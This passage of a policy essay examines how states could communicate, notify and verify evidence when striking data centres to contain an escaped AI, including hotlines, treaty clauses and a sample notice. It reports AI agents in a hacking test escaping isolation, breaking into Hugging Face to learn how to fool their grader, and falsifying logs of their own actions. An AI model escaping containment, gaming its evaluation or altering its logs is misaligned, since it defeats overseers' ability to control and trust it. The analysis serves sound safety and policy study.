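| Yuyuan Tantian's scheme | Loss of control and escape, with deadlines and consequences for silence | Not specified | The incident only |
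| Separate channels for incidents and hostile acts | AI incidents on one, attacks attributed to states on others | Different offices | Only if the two messages arrive together |
| US–China defence telephone | Calls between defence officials | The defence ministries | Yes, if somebody answers |
| Planned military memorandum | Military crises | The two armed forces | Probably, depending on the text |
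| CATALINK | Short texts in any crisis | National leaders | Yes, if both governments adopt it |

The simplest fix would be to join the two tracks. An alert on the AI channel could go automatically to the military duty officers on both sides, with a reference number that any later military message would repeat. Officers who saw a missile on their screens could then connect it to the escaped model they had heard about the day before. An attacker could file a false alert to prepare its story, so the number would link the two messages without proving that either was true.

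### A link that outlasts the internet

A containment strike may well damage the channels ordinarily used to explain it. A dedicated circuit between two capitals does not rely on the systems that direct public internet traffic, so it could survive a shutdown that disrupted only those systems. It might still run through the same undersea cables as the internet. The designers of the 1963 link guarded against cable failure by adding a radio circuit. A Danish bulldozer and a Finnish farmer's plough each reportedly cut the cable in its early years. Satellites later gave the link another path. A HEMP burst could threaten several paths at once, so a state planning such a burst would be wise to send its message before the explosion.

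Adding more paths helps less than one might expect if they all need the same electricity. Suppose each of two links fails 10% of the time for reasons of its own, and a power failure that disables both has a 5% chance of happening during the crisis. The chance of losing contact is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 6%.

A third link would only reduce this to about 5.1%. If the first two links had generators that reliably kept them running through the blackout, the chance would fall to 1%. The generators also need fuel for days rather than hours, because a government may want to explain a second strike as well as the first.

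CATALINK's design is meant to handle both physical damage and distrust. Leaders would type on a simple, single-purpose device, and a mesh of relays would carry the message by several kinds of radio, so that no single cable or satellite was essential. IST plans to make the hardware and software open to inspection, since neither Beijing nor Washington would put a sealed device built by the other in its leader's office. A rogue AI could then study the design too, but the system could still be secure if its security depends on secret keys that officials carry by hand, as they once carried the paper tapes. However, the device can't protect a leader from a forged message that someone at the other end sends with genuine keys.

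### A checklist

A government deciding whether to rely on a channel during a containment strike could ask these questions, preferably well before it needs to contain an AI.

1. **Do the rules cover the military action?** A channel for "AI incidents" may leave the sender's own attack to another office. The text should say which link carries news of a strike, including one against a model that belongs to the other side.
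2. **Does the message reach the people judging the missile warning?** It should reach the officers on the warning conference and an aide who can wake the leader within about ten minutes, at any hour. A prompt receipt from a trade ministry would not count.
3. **Can it arrive without the receiver's consent?** Beijing could decline a telephone call in 2023. It could not have stopped a text from printing, though it could have declined to answer.
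4. **Is most of the message ready?** Both sides should hold translated forms with spaces for the place, the time, the kind of weapon and the number of weapons. Officers also need standing orders to send the form, since India reportedly left its hotline unused after the BrahMos launch.
5. **Can the receiver check who sent it without a computer the AI might control?** Codes on paper would do. A recognisable voice would not.
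6. **Would it work with the internet down and the power off?** It needs at least two paths that share no cable, satellite or power supply, equipment shielded against HEMP, and several days of fuel.
7. **Have the operators practised with real officials?** An hourly test proves that the machines work. An unannounced drill at night would show whether anybody wakes the leader's aide.
8. **Can the two sides exchange a question and an answer in time?** In 1967 the first exchange took about an hour. For a missile already in flight, the useful limit is probably under ten minutes.
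9. **Will it stay open after the explosion?** Russia announced that it would suspend the Syrian deconfliction line after the Shayrat strike, and China cut off several military talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House. An agreement could require both sides to keep the link running in exactly those circumstances.
10. **Do both sides know what to do if it goes dead?** They could agree to switch to a named second link at once and to treat a silent line as a fault until other evidence points to an attack. An attacker could exploit that rule by cutting the line itself, so neither side should let the rule delay the protection of its own forces.

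## What states could agree before a crisis

India reportedly never used its hotline to Pakistan after its missile went astray in 2022. A notification regime is meant to remove the choice to stay silent by requiring states to tell each other about certain events or military activities, in a set form and within a set time. Nuclear-armed states have signed several such agreements since 1971, mostly about accidents, missile tests and routine military activity. None was written for a deliberate attack on another country's computers, but many of the clauses a containment agreement would need already exist.

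### What existing agreements oblige states to do

The oldest of these agreements, a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They must also do so if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. If a rogue AI got into American radar networks, Washington could therefore already be obliged to tell Moscow. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each state must act so as to make misinterpretation less likely. That is close to a rule for containment strikes, but it would not cover a conventional attack on a data centre, which is not a nuclear incident.

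The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April, but Moscow didn't announce it until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to report "forthwith" an accident that may spread radioactivity abroad. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then pass on the likely cause and expected course as it learns them. This is probably the best model for reporting an AI escape, because the duty doesn't depend on fault and a state has to report before its engineers understand what happened. However, an AI escape might be easier to hide than a nuclear accident, because neighbours can measure radioactivity but might have nothing to measure when an AI escapes.

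Missile launches have the most precise rules. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The launching state decides how large an impact area to declare, and for a submarine launch it need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. A state planning a containment strike would need the same latitude if it didn't want to name the target building. Read literally, the agreement already requires the United States to give Russia a day's notice before firing such a missile at a data centre anywhere in the world, though its drafters were thinking of tests.

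These notices pass through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals. The centres can also send "goodwill" messages that no treaty requires.

China and the United States have no comparable launch agreement. China and Russia have had one since 2009, covering longer-range missiles fired towards the other country. In 2020 they extended it for ten years. China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it had no duty to do so. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles, so even a planned BrahMos flight would not have required notice under it.

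Some agreements regulate behaviour as well as messages. In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to begin "urgent consultations" whenever a situation seemed to risk nuclear war between them. Four months later the United States put its forces on alert worldwide and left the Soviet Union to notice for itself. The agreement set no deadline or form for the consultations and named no office to handle them, which may be one reason it had so little effect.

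The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities is more practical. It covers troops who stray across a border, harmful lasers, activity in agreed "special caution areas", and interference with the other side's command networks that could cause injury or damage. It also gives officers radio frequencies and stock phrases for resolving an incident on the spot. If a hunter program spread into a Russian military network, the Americans would have to end the interference, which they could do only if they still controlled the program.

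India and Pakistan went further and agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. They signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it has been in force since 1991. Every 1 January they exchange lists of these installations with their latitude and longitude. They have kept this up through several crises, and did so again in January 2026, less than a year after four days of air and missile strikes on each other. The lists are reliable only if each government declares all its installations, and after the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant.

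| Agreement | Status in late 2026 | What a containment agreement could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet nuclear accidents, 1971 | In force with Russia | Immediate notice of interference with warning systems |
| US–Soviet prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | In force with Russia | A duty to consult, with a deadline added |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | In force for most countries | Reporting before the cause is known |
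| Risk reduction centres, 1987, and launch notices, 1988 | In force with Russia | A staffed office, a fixed form and 24 hours' notice |
| US–Soviet dangerous military activities, 1989 | In force with Russia | No interference with command networks |
| India–Pakistan nuclear installations, 1988 | In force | Lists of protected sites |
| China–Russia launch notices, 2009 | In force, after the 2020 extension | A precedent that includes China |
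| US–Russia cyber measures, 2013 | A political arrangement, apparently dormant | Technical and political messages about one incident |
| New START, 2010 | Expired on 5 February 2026 | A ban on interfering with satellites |

The American–Soviet agreements have no fixed end date, and neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have withdrawn from any of them. The 2013 cyber measures were not a treaty, and a Russian security official said in 2022 that the Americans had closed the channel.

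New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. When it expired, the two countries lost their caps of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. They also lost the legal basis for up to 18 inspections a year, twice-yearly data exchanges and frequent messages about the movement of individual weapons. Most of this had already stopped, because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Launch notices survived because they rest on the 1988 agreement. For a containment strike, the most important loss may be the promise not to interfere with the satellites each side uses to check on the other. While the treaty was in force, an officer who saw a satellite fail during an AI emergency could have noted that interference would violate a treaty as well as customary practice.

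### What experts have proposed for AI

The September 2026 proposals come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents one American and one Chinese view in a pair of essays. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different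 degrees of autonomy.

Both sets of rules would help an observing state a little. If Washington had promised that no American program would enter Chinese nuclear networks without a human order, Beijing could hold a person responsible for anything it found there. But the rules concern machines that attack by mistake. Humans would order a containment strike on purpose, so a human-controlled strike on a Chinese data centre would comply with most of the rules.

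An earlier paper from the dialogue, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, has the same gap. It sorts the government actions that might start an AI-powered military crisis by whether they disrupt or destroy, and by whether they are intentional or accidental. A containment strike would count as "intentional destruction", the same category as an act of war. In response, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposes agreed definitions for each category, notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, standard messages for when such a system does something unintended, and a joint method of checking that a text or voice is genuine. Negotiators could fairly easily add a category for deliberate acts that are not meant as attacks on the state they hit, though defining it would take longer.

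Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the official AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not class them as arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. US Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed an emergency channel to Beijing that would cover loss of control, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), but her plan is not law.

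The Tsinghua researcher Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for signs of hostile intent. But her colleague Sun Chenghao advises China and the United States to deepen the principles they already share first, rather than rush into substantive military talks. Their essays appear in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Sun's caution is understandable, but it would delay discussion of the military questions that a containment strike raises.

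### Permission in advance

A few people would go much further and put the right to strike into a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building it. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, but MIRI was still promoting the draft in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026).

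Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions". A party with "credible evidence" that somebody is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and nobody may use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The acting state must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose, names the target and commits the state to stop once specified conditions are met. The other parties promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

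Rules of this kind would give an observing state a recognised category for the strike, a public statement to compare with what its radars showed, and a stated point at which the bombing should end. Scher and colleagues argue that states would take such action anyway if they were frightened enough, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. The deterrence argument is fair for secret programmes, because a government that knows exactly what will get its data centre bombed may decide not to build it.

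But the draft fits a runaway AI badly. It authorises action against activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence, and a company whose model has escaped may have had no such aim. The ordinary procedure is also slow. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and if the council then calls an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to open the site. Six days is 518,400 seconds. The one-terabyte AI in the earlier example, which needed 800 seconds to copy itself, could do so

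518,400 ÷ 800 = 648 times.

An inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. But its rival could bomb that site as a Protective Action without prior approval. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty on the website for the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that can order an inspection by majority vote. This removes the veto, but the attacker still decides whether to strike.

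Critics have good reason to worry that AI safety could become a pretext for attack. Baptista and Chen note that China already argues against using it as an excuse for technological barriers, and China would presumably object more strongly to using it to justify missile strikes. The historical examples in MIRI's commentary won't reassure Beijing. Apart from UN sanctions and inspections, they are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The United States took part, or reportedly took part, in all three attacks, and neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

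Cyprus shows how advance permission can go wrong even when the trigger is real. One of the 1960 treaties on Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone there if they could not act together, "with the sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order that the treaties had set up. In July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded, citing that clause. Its troops went on to occupy more than a third of Cyprus and are still there. The words "sole aim" did little to restrain Turkey, and MIRI's ban on pretexts relies on similar language.

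Permission in advance also rests on disputed law. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI reads this as allowing pre-emptive action against superintelligence because the threat is so large and fast, but many governments would reject that reading. In practice, the promise not to retaliate would be the weakest clause, because a nuclear-armed state that thought its own project was safe would be unlikely to feel bound by it after being bombed.

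### A sample agreement

The agreement sketched here covers notice of a strike. It would not change whether a strike abroad is lawful, and the struck state would keep its right to respond. The acting state would promise to make its strike recognisable as AI containment, and the observing state would promise not to answer a recognisable strike with nuclear weapons. The United States, China and Russia would sign first. All the numbers are starting points for negotiation.

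| Action | Notice to the other parties | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a large data centre at home | Within an hour afterwards, if foreign users lose service | None |
| A regional blackout at home, or cutting the country off from the internet | When it begins, at the latest | Hotlines stay on |
| Releasing a program that hunts the AI | 24 hours before, with a way for defenders to recognise it | Only in networks whose governments consent; never in nuclear command networks |
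| Disrupting international internet traffic | 24 hours before | All parties consent |
| Conventional strike at home | 30 minutes before launch | No ballistic missiles |
| Conventional strike abroad | 30 minutes before launch, after a request to the host | At most four weapons in 24 hours; no ballistic missiles |
| Nuclear explosion anywhere, including space | None, because the agreement forbids it | No exceptions |

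The agreement allows aircraft and cruise missiles but bans ballistic missiles, because even a single one heading for Russia would meet a condition for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. It also bans nuclear explosions because, in the worked example, even a truthful message could not bring the odds of a first strike after a HEMP burst below the launch threshold. Washington and Moscow already promised in a 1963 treaty not to set off nuclear explosions in space, but lawyers dispute whether the treaty applies in wartime, and China never joined it.

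Half an hour's notice is a compromise between giving the rival enough warning and giving the AI too much. The attacker would at first name only an area about 200 kilometres across, then identify the exact building ten minutes before impact. In that time, the AI in the example could copy only three-quarters of itself. The plan would fail if the AI had a faster connection or had already copied itself.

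**States could agree on sites that nobody may hit.** These would include early-warning radars and the substations that supply them, satellite ground stations, nuclear command posts and their communication links, missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, warhead stores, nuclear power stations and hotline equipment. The parties would exchange lists each January, as India and Pakistan do. No state would reveal the exact location of a secret command post, so each could list zones instead of points, choose their size within an agreed total, and include some empty ones. In return, it could not put large AI data centres inside a zone, because protected sites would otherwise become the safest place to keep a dangerous project.

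**The host's right to act first.** The acting state must ask the host, the government of the country where the AI is running, to disconnect the building from outside networks and then switch it off. The host has two hours to comply. If it does, and lets the acting state confirm this, the acting state does not strike. If the host refuses, it must give a reason and may offer evidence that the AI is under control. If the acting state cannot reach the host by two separate channels, it must keep trying for the full two hours before it sends a strike notice.

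The United States has long claimed a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unable or unwilling" to deal with them, and it has not always asked that country first. In May 2011 American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, without first telling its government. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said the Pakistanis might have alerted the target. Governments would be tempted to reason the same way about an AI that could read its host's email. The sample agreement still requires them to ask the host first, because it exists to prevent surprise attacks on nuclear-armed states. To avoid alerting the AI, the request can go on paper or over a direct link to the host's leaders, who could send someone to pull out the cables before telling the engineers.

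**What the observing state does on receipt.** These duties would have to be standing orders, so that no officer has to wait for the leadership to agree on a reply:

1. Acknowledge the notice within five minutes, repeating its number. This does not imply consent.
2. Give it to the officers who assess missile warnings and to the leader's aide.
3. Compare every weapon that the sensors detect with the number, type, time and area in the notice.
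4. Move bombers, mobile missiles and submarines to safety if it wishes. The acting state agrees in advance not to treat this as preparation for an attack.
5. Refrain from using nuclear weapons in response to anything that matches the notice. If something doesn't match, ask about it at once. The promise doesn't cover weapons outside the notice.

The acting state may not raise the alert level of its nuclear forces or launch any other long-range missile during the notice period. It must also keep the line open, send a new notice before any second strike and begin sharing its evidence within a day.

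### A sample notice

Each side would hold this form in its own language, with the fixed wording translated in advance, so an officer would only have to fill in the entries. The example is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Containment notice** | **No. 14. Strike on the territory of another party** |
| From and to | State A to State B |
| Sent | 05:40 UTC, 3 March |
| Earlier messages | AI incident alert No. 9, 2 March. Request to State B to disconnect and switch off, 03:10 today. Refused 04:50. |
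| Purpose | To destroy computers running an AI system that is outside human control. We are not attacking your armed forces. |
| Area | Circle 200 km across, centred on the point in the attached sheet. Exact building to follow 10 minutes before impact. |
| Weapons | Two cruise missiles with conventional warheads. No others. |
| Launch | Between 06:10 and 06:25 UTC |
| Protected zones | No weapon will enter one. |
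| Our nuclear forces | Alert level unchanged. No other long-range launches before 18:00 UTC. |
| How to stop this strike | Disconnect and switch off the site, and confirm by 06:05 UTC. |
| Please reply | By 05:45 UTC, repeating the number of this notice. |
| Next message | At impact, then every hour until 18:00 UTC |
| If this line fails | Use the second link on the agreed list. |
| Proof of sender | Code from sealed card 31 |
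| Rights | This notice does not ask State B to accept the strike. State B keeps all its rights. |

A duty officer could read it in about a minute. State B can also check most of the entries. It knows whether it received a request at 03:10, its radars can count two missiles more accurately than two hundred, and its technicians can cancel the strike by shutting down the building.

### A state that lies

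If State A sent this notice to disguise a first strike, it would give its victim half an hour's warning and an agreed right to send its bombers and submarines to safety. A government planning a surprise attack would hardly want that, so sending the notice would put a liar at a disadvantage, which a bare hotline message would not. The cap on weapons also limits the damage. Four missiles could destroy at most about 4% of the hundred or so Chinese silos that probably hold missiles, and a fifth missile on the radar would show that the notice was false.

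The cap protects command posts less well, because a few missiles might be enough to kill a country's leaders. The protected zones help only if radar can show in time that a missile is heading for one, which is harder with cruise missiles because they fly low and can turn. An observing state would be wise to move its leaders as well as its bombers when a notice arrives.

A false notice would be more likely to work if State A had a smaller aim. State A could want to destroy a competitor's best data centre, in the manner of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and send a notice that was correct except that no AI had escaped. The agreement would not prevent this, but it would stop State B from mistaking the attack for a nuclear war. State B would also keep the right to retaliate by other means, which is the main reason not to permit such strikes in advance. Both states would then need evidence they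 could each examine to judge whether State A had told the truth.

### A state that notifies too late

Lateness is probably a more common failing than deceit. An honest government might lose an hour to an argument among its lawyers, or its officers might fill in the wrong form. In the worked example, silence multiplied the odds of a first strike by five. Suppose that a good agreement and regular drills cut honest states' failures to send a message from one in ten to one in fifty, while attackers still stay silent half the time. Silence would then multiply the odds by

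0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25.

A missing notice becomes more frightening as states get better at sending them. After a conventional hit, when the odds of a first strike stood at 1 to 3, a missing notice would raise them to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, compared with 63% without the agreement.

If a late notice arrives before impact and matches what the sensors show, the observing state should therefore apply the same rules as for a punctual one and settle the breach later. If no notice has arrived, its officers should send a one-line query on both links before drawing conclusions from the silence. The acting state could also lodge a sealed notice with its own duty officers before the bombers take off, with orders to transmit it on time unless somebody cancels it, so that it would still go out if somebody forgot to order it.

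These rules slightly help an attacker, because it could send its notice at the last moment and deny its victim the half hour of warning. The observing state should accept a late notice as an explanation but not as a reason to delay moving its own forces.

### A state that never signed

A treaty cannot bind a country that hasn't joined it. If the AI is running in a country outside the agreement, the acting state would still have to send the host a request and notify the other parties. But the host would have promised nothing in return, and might have a protector with nuclear weapons. MIRI's treaty goes further by requiring its parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member states. The parties also deny those states advanced chips. Such a duty might keep Washington and Beijing from fighting over a third country's data centre,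 but it would also permit the two of them to act against everyone else, which is unlikely to attract new members.

The state that strikes could also be a non-member, and then there would be no notice. The parties' officers should know not to apply the 25-fold penalty for silence to a country that never promised to send notice. They would again have to judge the strike by the weapon, the target and what followed.

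Non-members matter most as observers. In the earlier illustration, there was about a 66% chance that all eight other nuclear-armed states would hold their fire. Suppose the agreement raises the individual chance from 95% to 99% for the two other founding members and leaves the remaining six where they were. The chance that all eight hold their fire becomes

0.99² × 0.95⁶ ≈ 72%.

If all eight had signed, it would be about 92%. The founders should therefore also send every notice of a worldwide action to the six outsiders, in the same form and at the same time. They should give the outsiders the codes for verifying these notices long before the outsiders have any reason to trust them.

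## Letting the rival check that an AI is out of control

Under the sample agreement, a state that carries out a containment strike must begin sharing its evidence within a day. Its rival would then have to judge whether an AI had been acting without human orders. This is a problem of attribution, which means working out who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended it. Investigators can often tell that an AI agent was at work because it takes thousands of steps faster than any human team could, but it is much harder to establish that no human ordered it to act.

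### Four explanations for the same attack

Suppose an AI agent breaks into power companies in several countries. It may have escaped from its operators, a government may have sent it, or a criminal may be using it to extort money. A government may also have sent it and then claimed that it escaped. To tell which happened, investigators would need to find out which machines the attack came from, which model was running on them, who was operating the model and what that person had told it to do.

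Investigators can rarely tell from the computers used in an intrusion who or what was behind it, because intruders of every kind work through other people's computers. They may learn more from the AI model that was used. If it runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can look up which customer was using it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, in which case the suspect may hold the only complete records.

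What the agent stole and which networks it attacked give some idea of the motive. Criminals usually ask for money eventually. A spy agency tends to collect secrets quietly and leave its own country's networks alone, while an escaped AI might attack those too. However, an escaped AI might also steal passwords and computing power, which looks much like espionage. A careful government could also let its agent damage a few domestic companies to make a false story more convincing.

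A government that ordered an attack and blamed its own AI would be the hardest to catch, because the model, the laboratory and nearly all the logs could be genuine. Logs can't rule out an order given in person. Investigators could also look at what the government did next. If it had really lost control, it would probably shut down every copy it could find, warn other victims and return whatever the agent had stolen. A lying government could do the same, but it would lose much of what it had gained.

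AI agents are likely to make this work harder, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which reports on a meeting of about fifty specialists in Washington. The specialists also worried that governments have too few people who can evaluate advanced models, and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the staff to fill the gap. A government might therefore depend on the company under suspicion to explain the evidence.

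### RAND's exercise

In Robot Insurgency, an exercise by Smith and colleagues that RAND published in October 2025, a simulated National Security Council committee had to choose a response before it had an answer. Fifty players, 17 of them current or former government officials, took part in four two-hour runs over two months.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly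 mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so attribution became the main gap in every run.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. Fear of a second attack could therefore lead a government to act before it knew who had carried out the first.

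In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a reliable way to trace an agent to its owner, a test to distinguish an accident from an intentional attack, and a back channel to China, set up in advance by both sides.

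The organisers supplied the answer, so the exercise did not show how anyone would arrive at it. A real committee would get an estimate, perhaps with one agency dissenting, and Beijing would have its own estimate. The organisers also chose the week's delay, though events the following summer suggest it was a reasonable guess.

### Hugging Face's unknown intruder

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models, running as large numbers of agents, were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found a way onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that might help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

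Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation. The company said it did not know which model was involved, and it could not tell whether somebody had misused a commercial model or was running an open-weight one. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

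OpenAI also did not know at first that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's records. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

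Hugging Face therefore did not know the source for a week after the intrusion ended. Neither company could have traced the attack alone, since Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI had the stolen keys but did not know of the theft. The match between their records was convincing partly because each company had collected its own before it knew what the other had, so neither could have shaped its evidence to fit.

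Two rival governments would find it harder to make such a match. OpenAI was willing to admit fault, and neither company feared an imminent military strike by the other. A government that found a rival's passwords on a server in one of its own laboratories might prefer not to disclose the discovery.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company discovered that somebody or something had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. If the US government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have said no in good faith. A host government could likewise refuse to switch off a model because it sincerely but wrongly believes the model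 is under control.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes a similar comment from Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI. The article then describes a scenario in which a criminal's AI agent cuts off part of the American power grid, American hawks blame China, and a cycle of retaliation ends in war. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that officials were unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation would probably stay limited even if they did. The July incident gives Joshi some support, because Hugging Face named no suspect until it had evidence, but that incident involved no deaths or power cuts.

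### What an outside check required

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what its models had done. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

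They had far better access than a rival government could expect. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But they had only about 285 transcripts on their first two visits, so they had to revise their account considerably as more data arrived. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away as a precaution. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from the published report.

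Their work corrected the account of what the agents were trying to do, which would matter a lot after a containment strike. Hugging Face had inferred from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts suggested instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's software would mark them, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's inference was close, but only the agents' recorded reasoning revealed their purpose. Someone else would usually hold the records that an observing state most needs.

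In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified the log of what they had done. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated marker rather than people. But the researchers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful ones. After a real escape, an honest government might hand over evidence that the AI had altered, and then appear to be lying when the rival's engineers noticed.

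Inspectors who were short of time could check a random sample. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsification and the inspectors recognise every one they see, a sample of 50 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

If the dispute depended on a single altered transcript among the 1,300, the same sample of 50 would have only about a 4% chance (50 ÷ 1,300) of including it. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread tampering but would probably miss one deleted order.

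Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to let AI agents read most of it. The agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to protect the others, but were not confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to examine the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

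In a joint inquiry, Washington and Beijing might each reject an analysis by the other country's AI model. The two sides could run both models on the same data and have people look into the disagreements. That would be slower, but each government would have a reason to trust at least its own model's analysis.

### What an acting state could show

If the AI escaped from the acting state's own laboratory, that state would have the AI's instructions and logs. If it escaped in the rival's country, the acting state might have only what its spies had collected and the traces the AI left on networks it attacked. The acting state would then have to tell the rival that the rival's own laboratory had lost control, and sharing its best evidence might reveal how it knew.

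The times below for logs draw on the July incident, and the others are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it could show | Secret it gives away | How somebody could fake it | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and logs | What people told the AI to do, and where it departed from that | How the model works and what it can do | Leave out the real order; the AI may also alter its own logs | Hours for a first reading, weeks for a reliable one |
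| Network traffic | Where the AI connected, and when | Which networks the state can watch, including foreign ones | Invent or replay traffic, though victims' records might contradict it | Hours to days |
| Records of computing use | That a large job was running, and when it stopped | How much computing power the state has | Run something else on the same chips | Minutes for an electricity reading, days for chip records |
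| A copy of the model | How it tends to behave | The laboratory's most valuable secret, and a dangerous program | Hand over a different or retrained model | Weeks |
| Access to the site and staff | Whether the machines and people match the records | The building's layout, equipment and security | Stage the site and coach the staff | Hours if inspectors live nearby, otherwise days |

Of everything in the table, only the electricity reading fits into the 21 minutes that a government had to decide in the earlier illustration, and it can't show what anyone intended. Wijk and colleagues published 28 days after they first arrived at OpenAI. That is 40,320 minutes, or

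40,320 ÷ 21 = 1,920 times

as long as the government would have. Jointly checked evidence may be far more convincing than a message, but it would arrive in time only to influence what happened after the first day.

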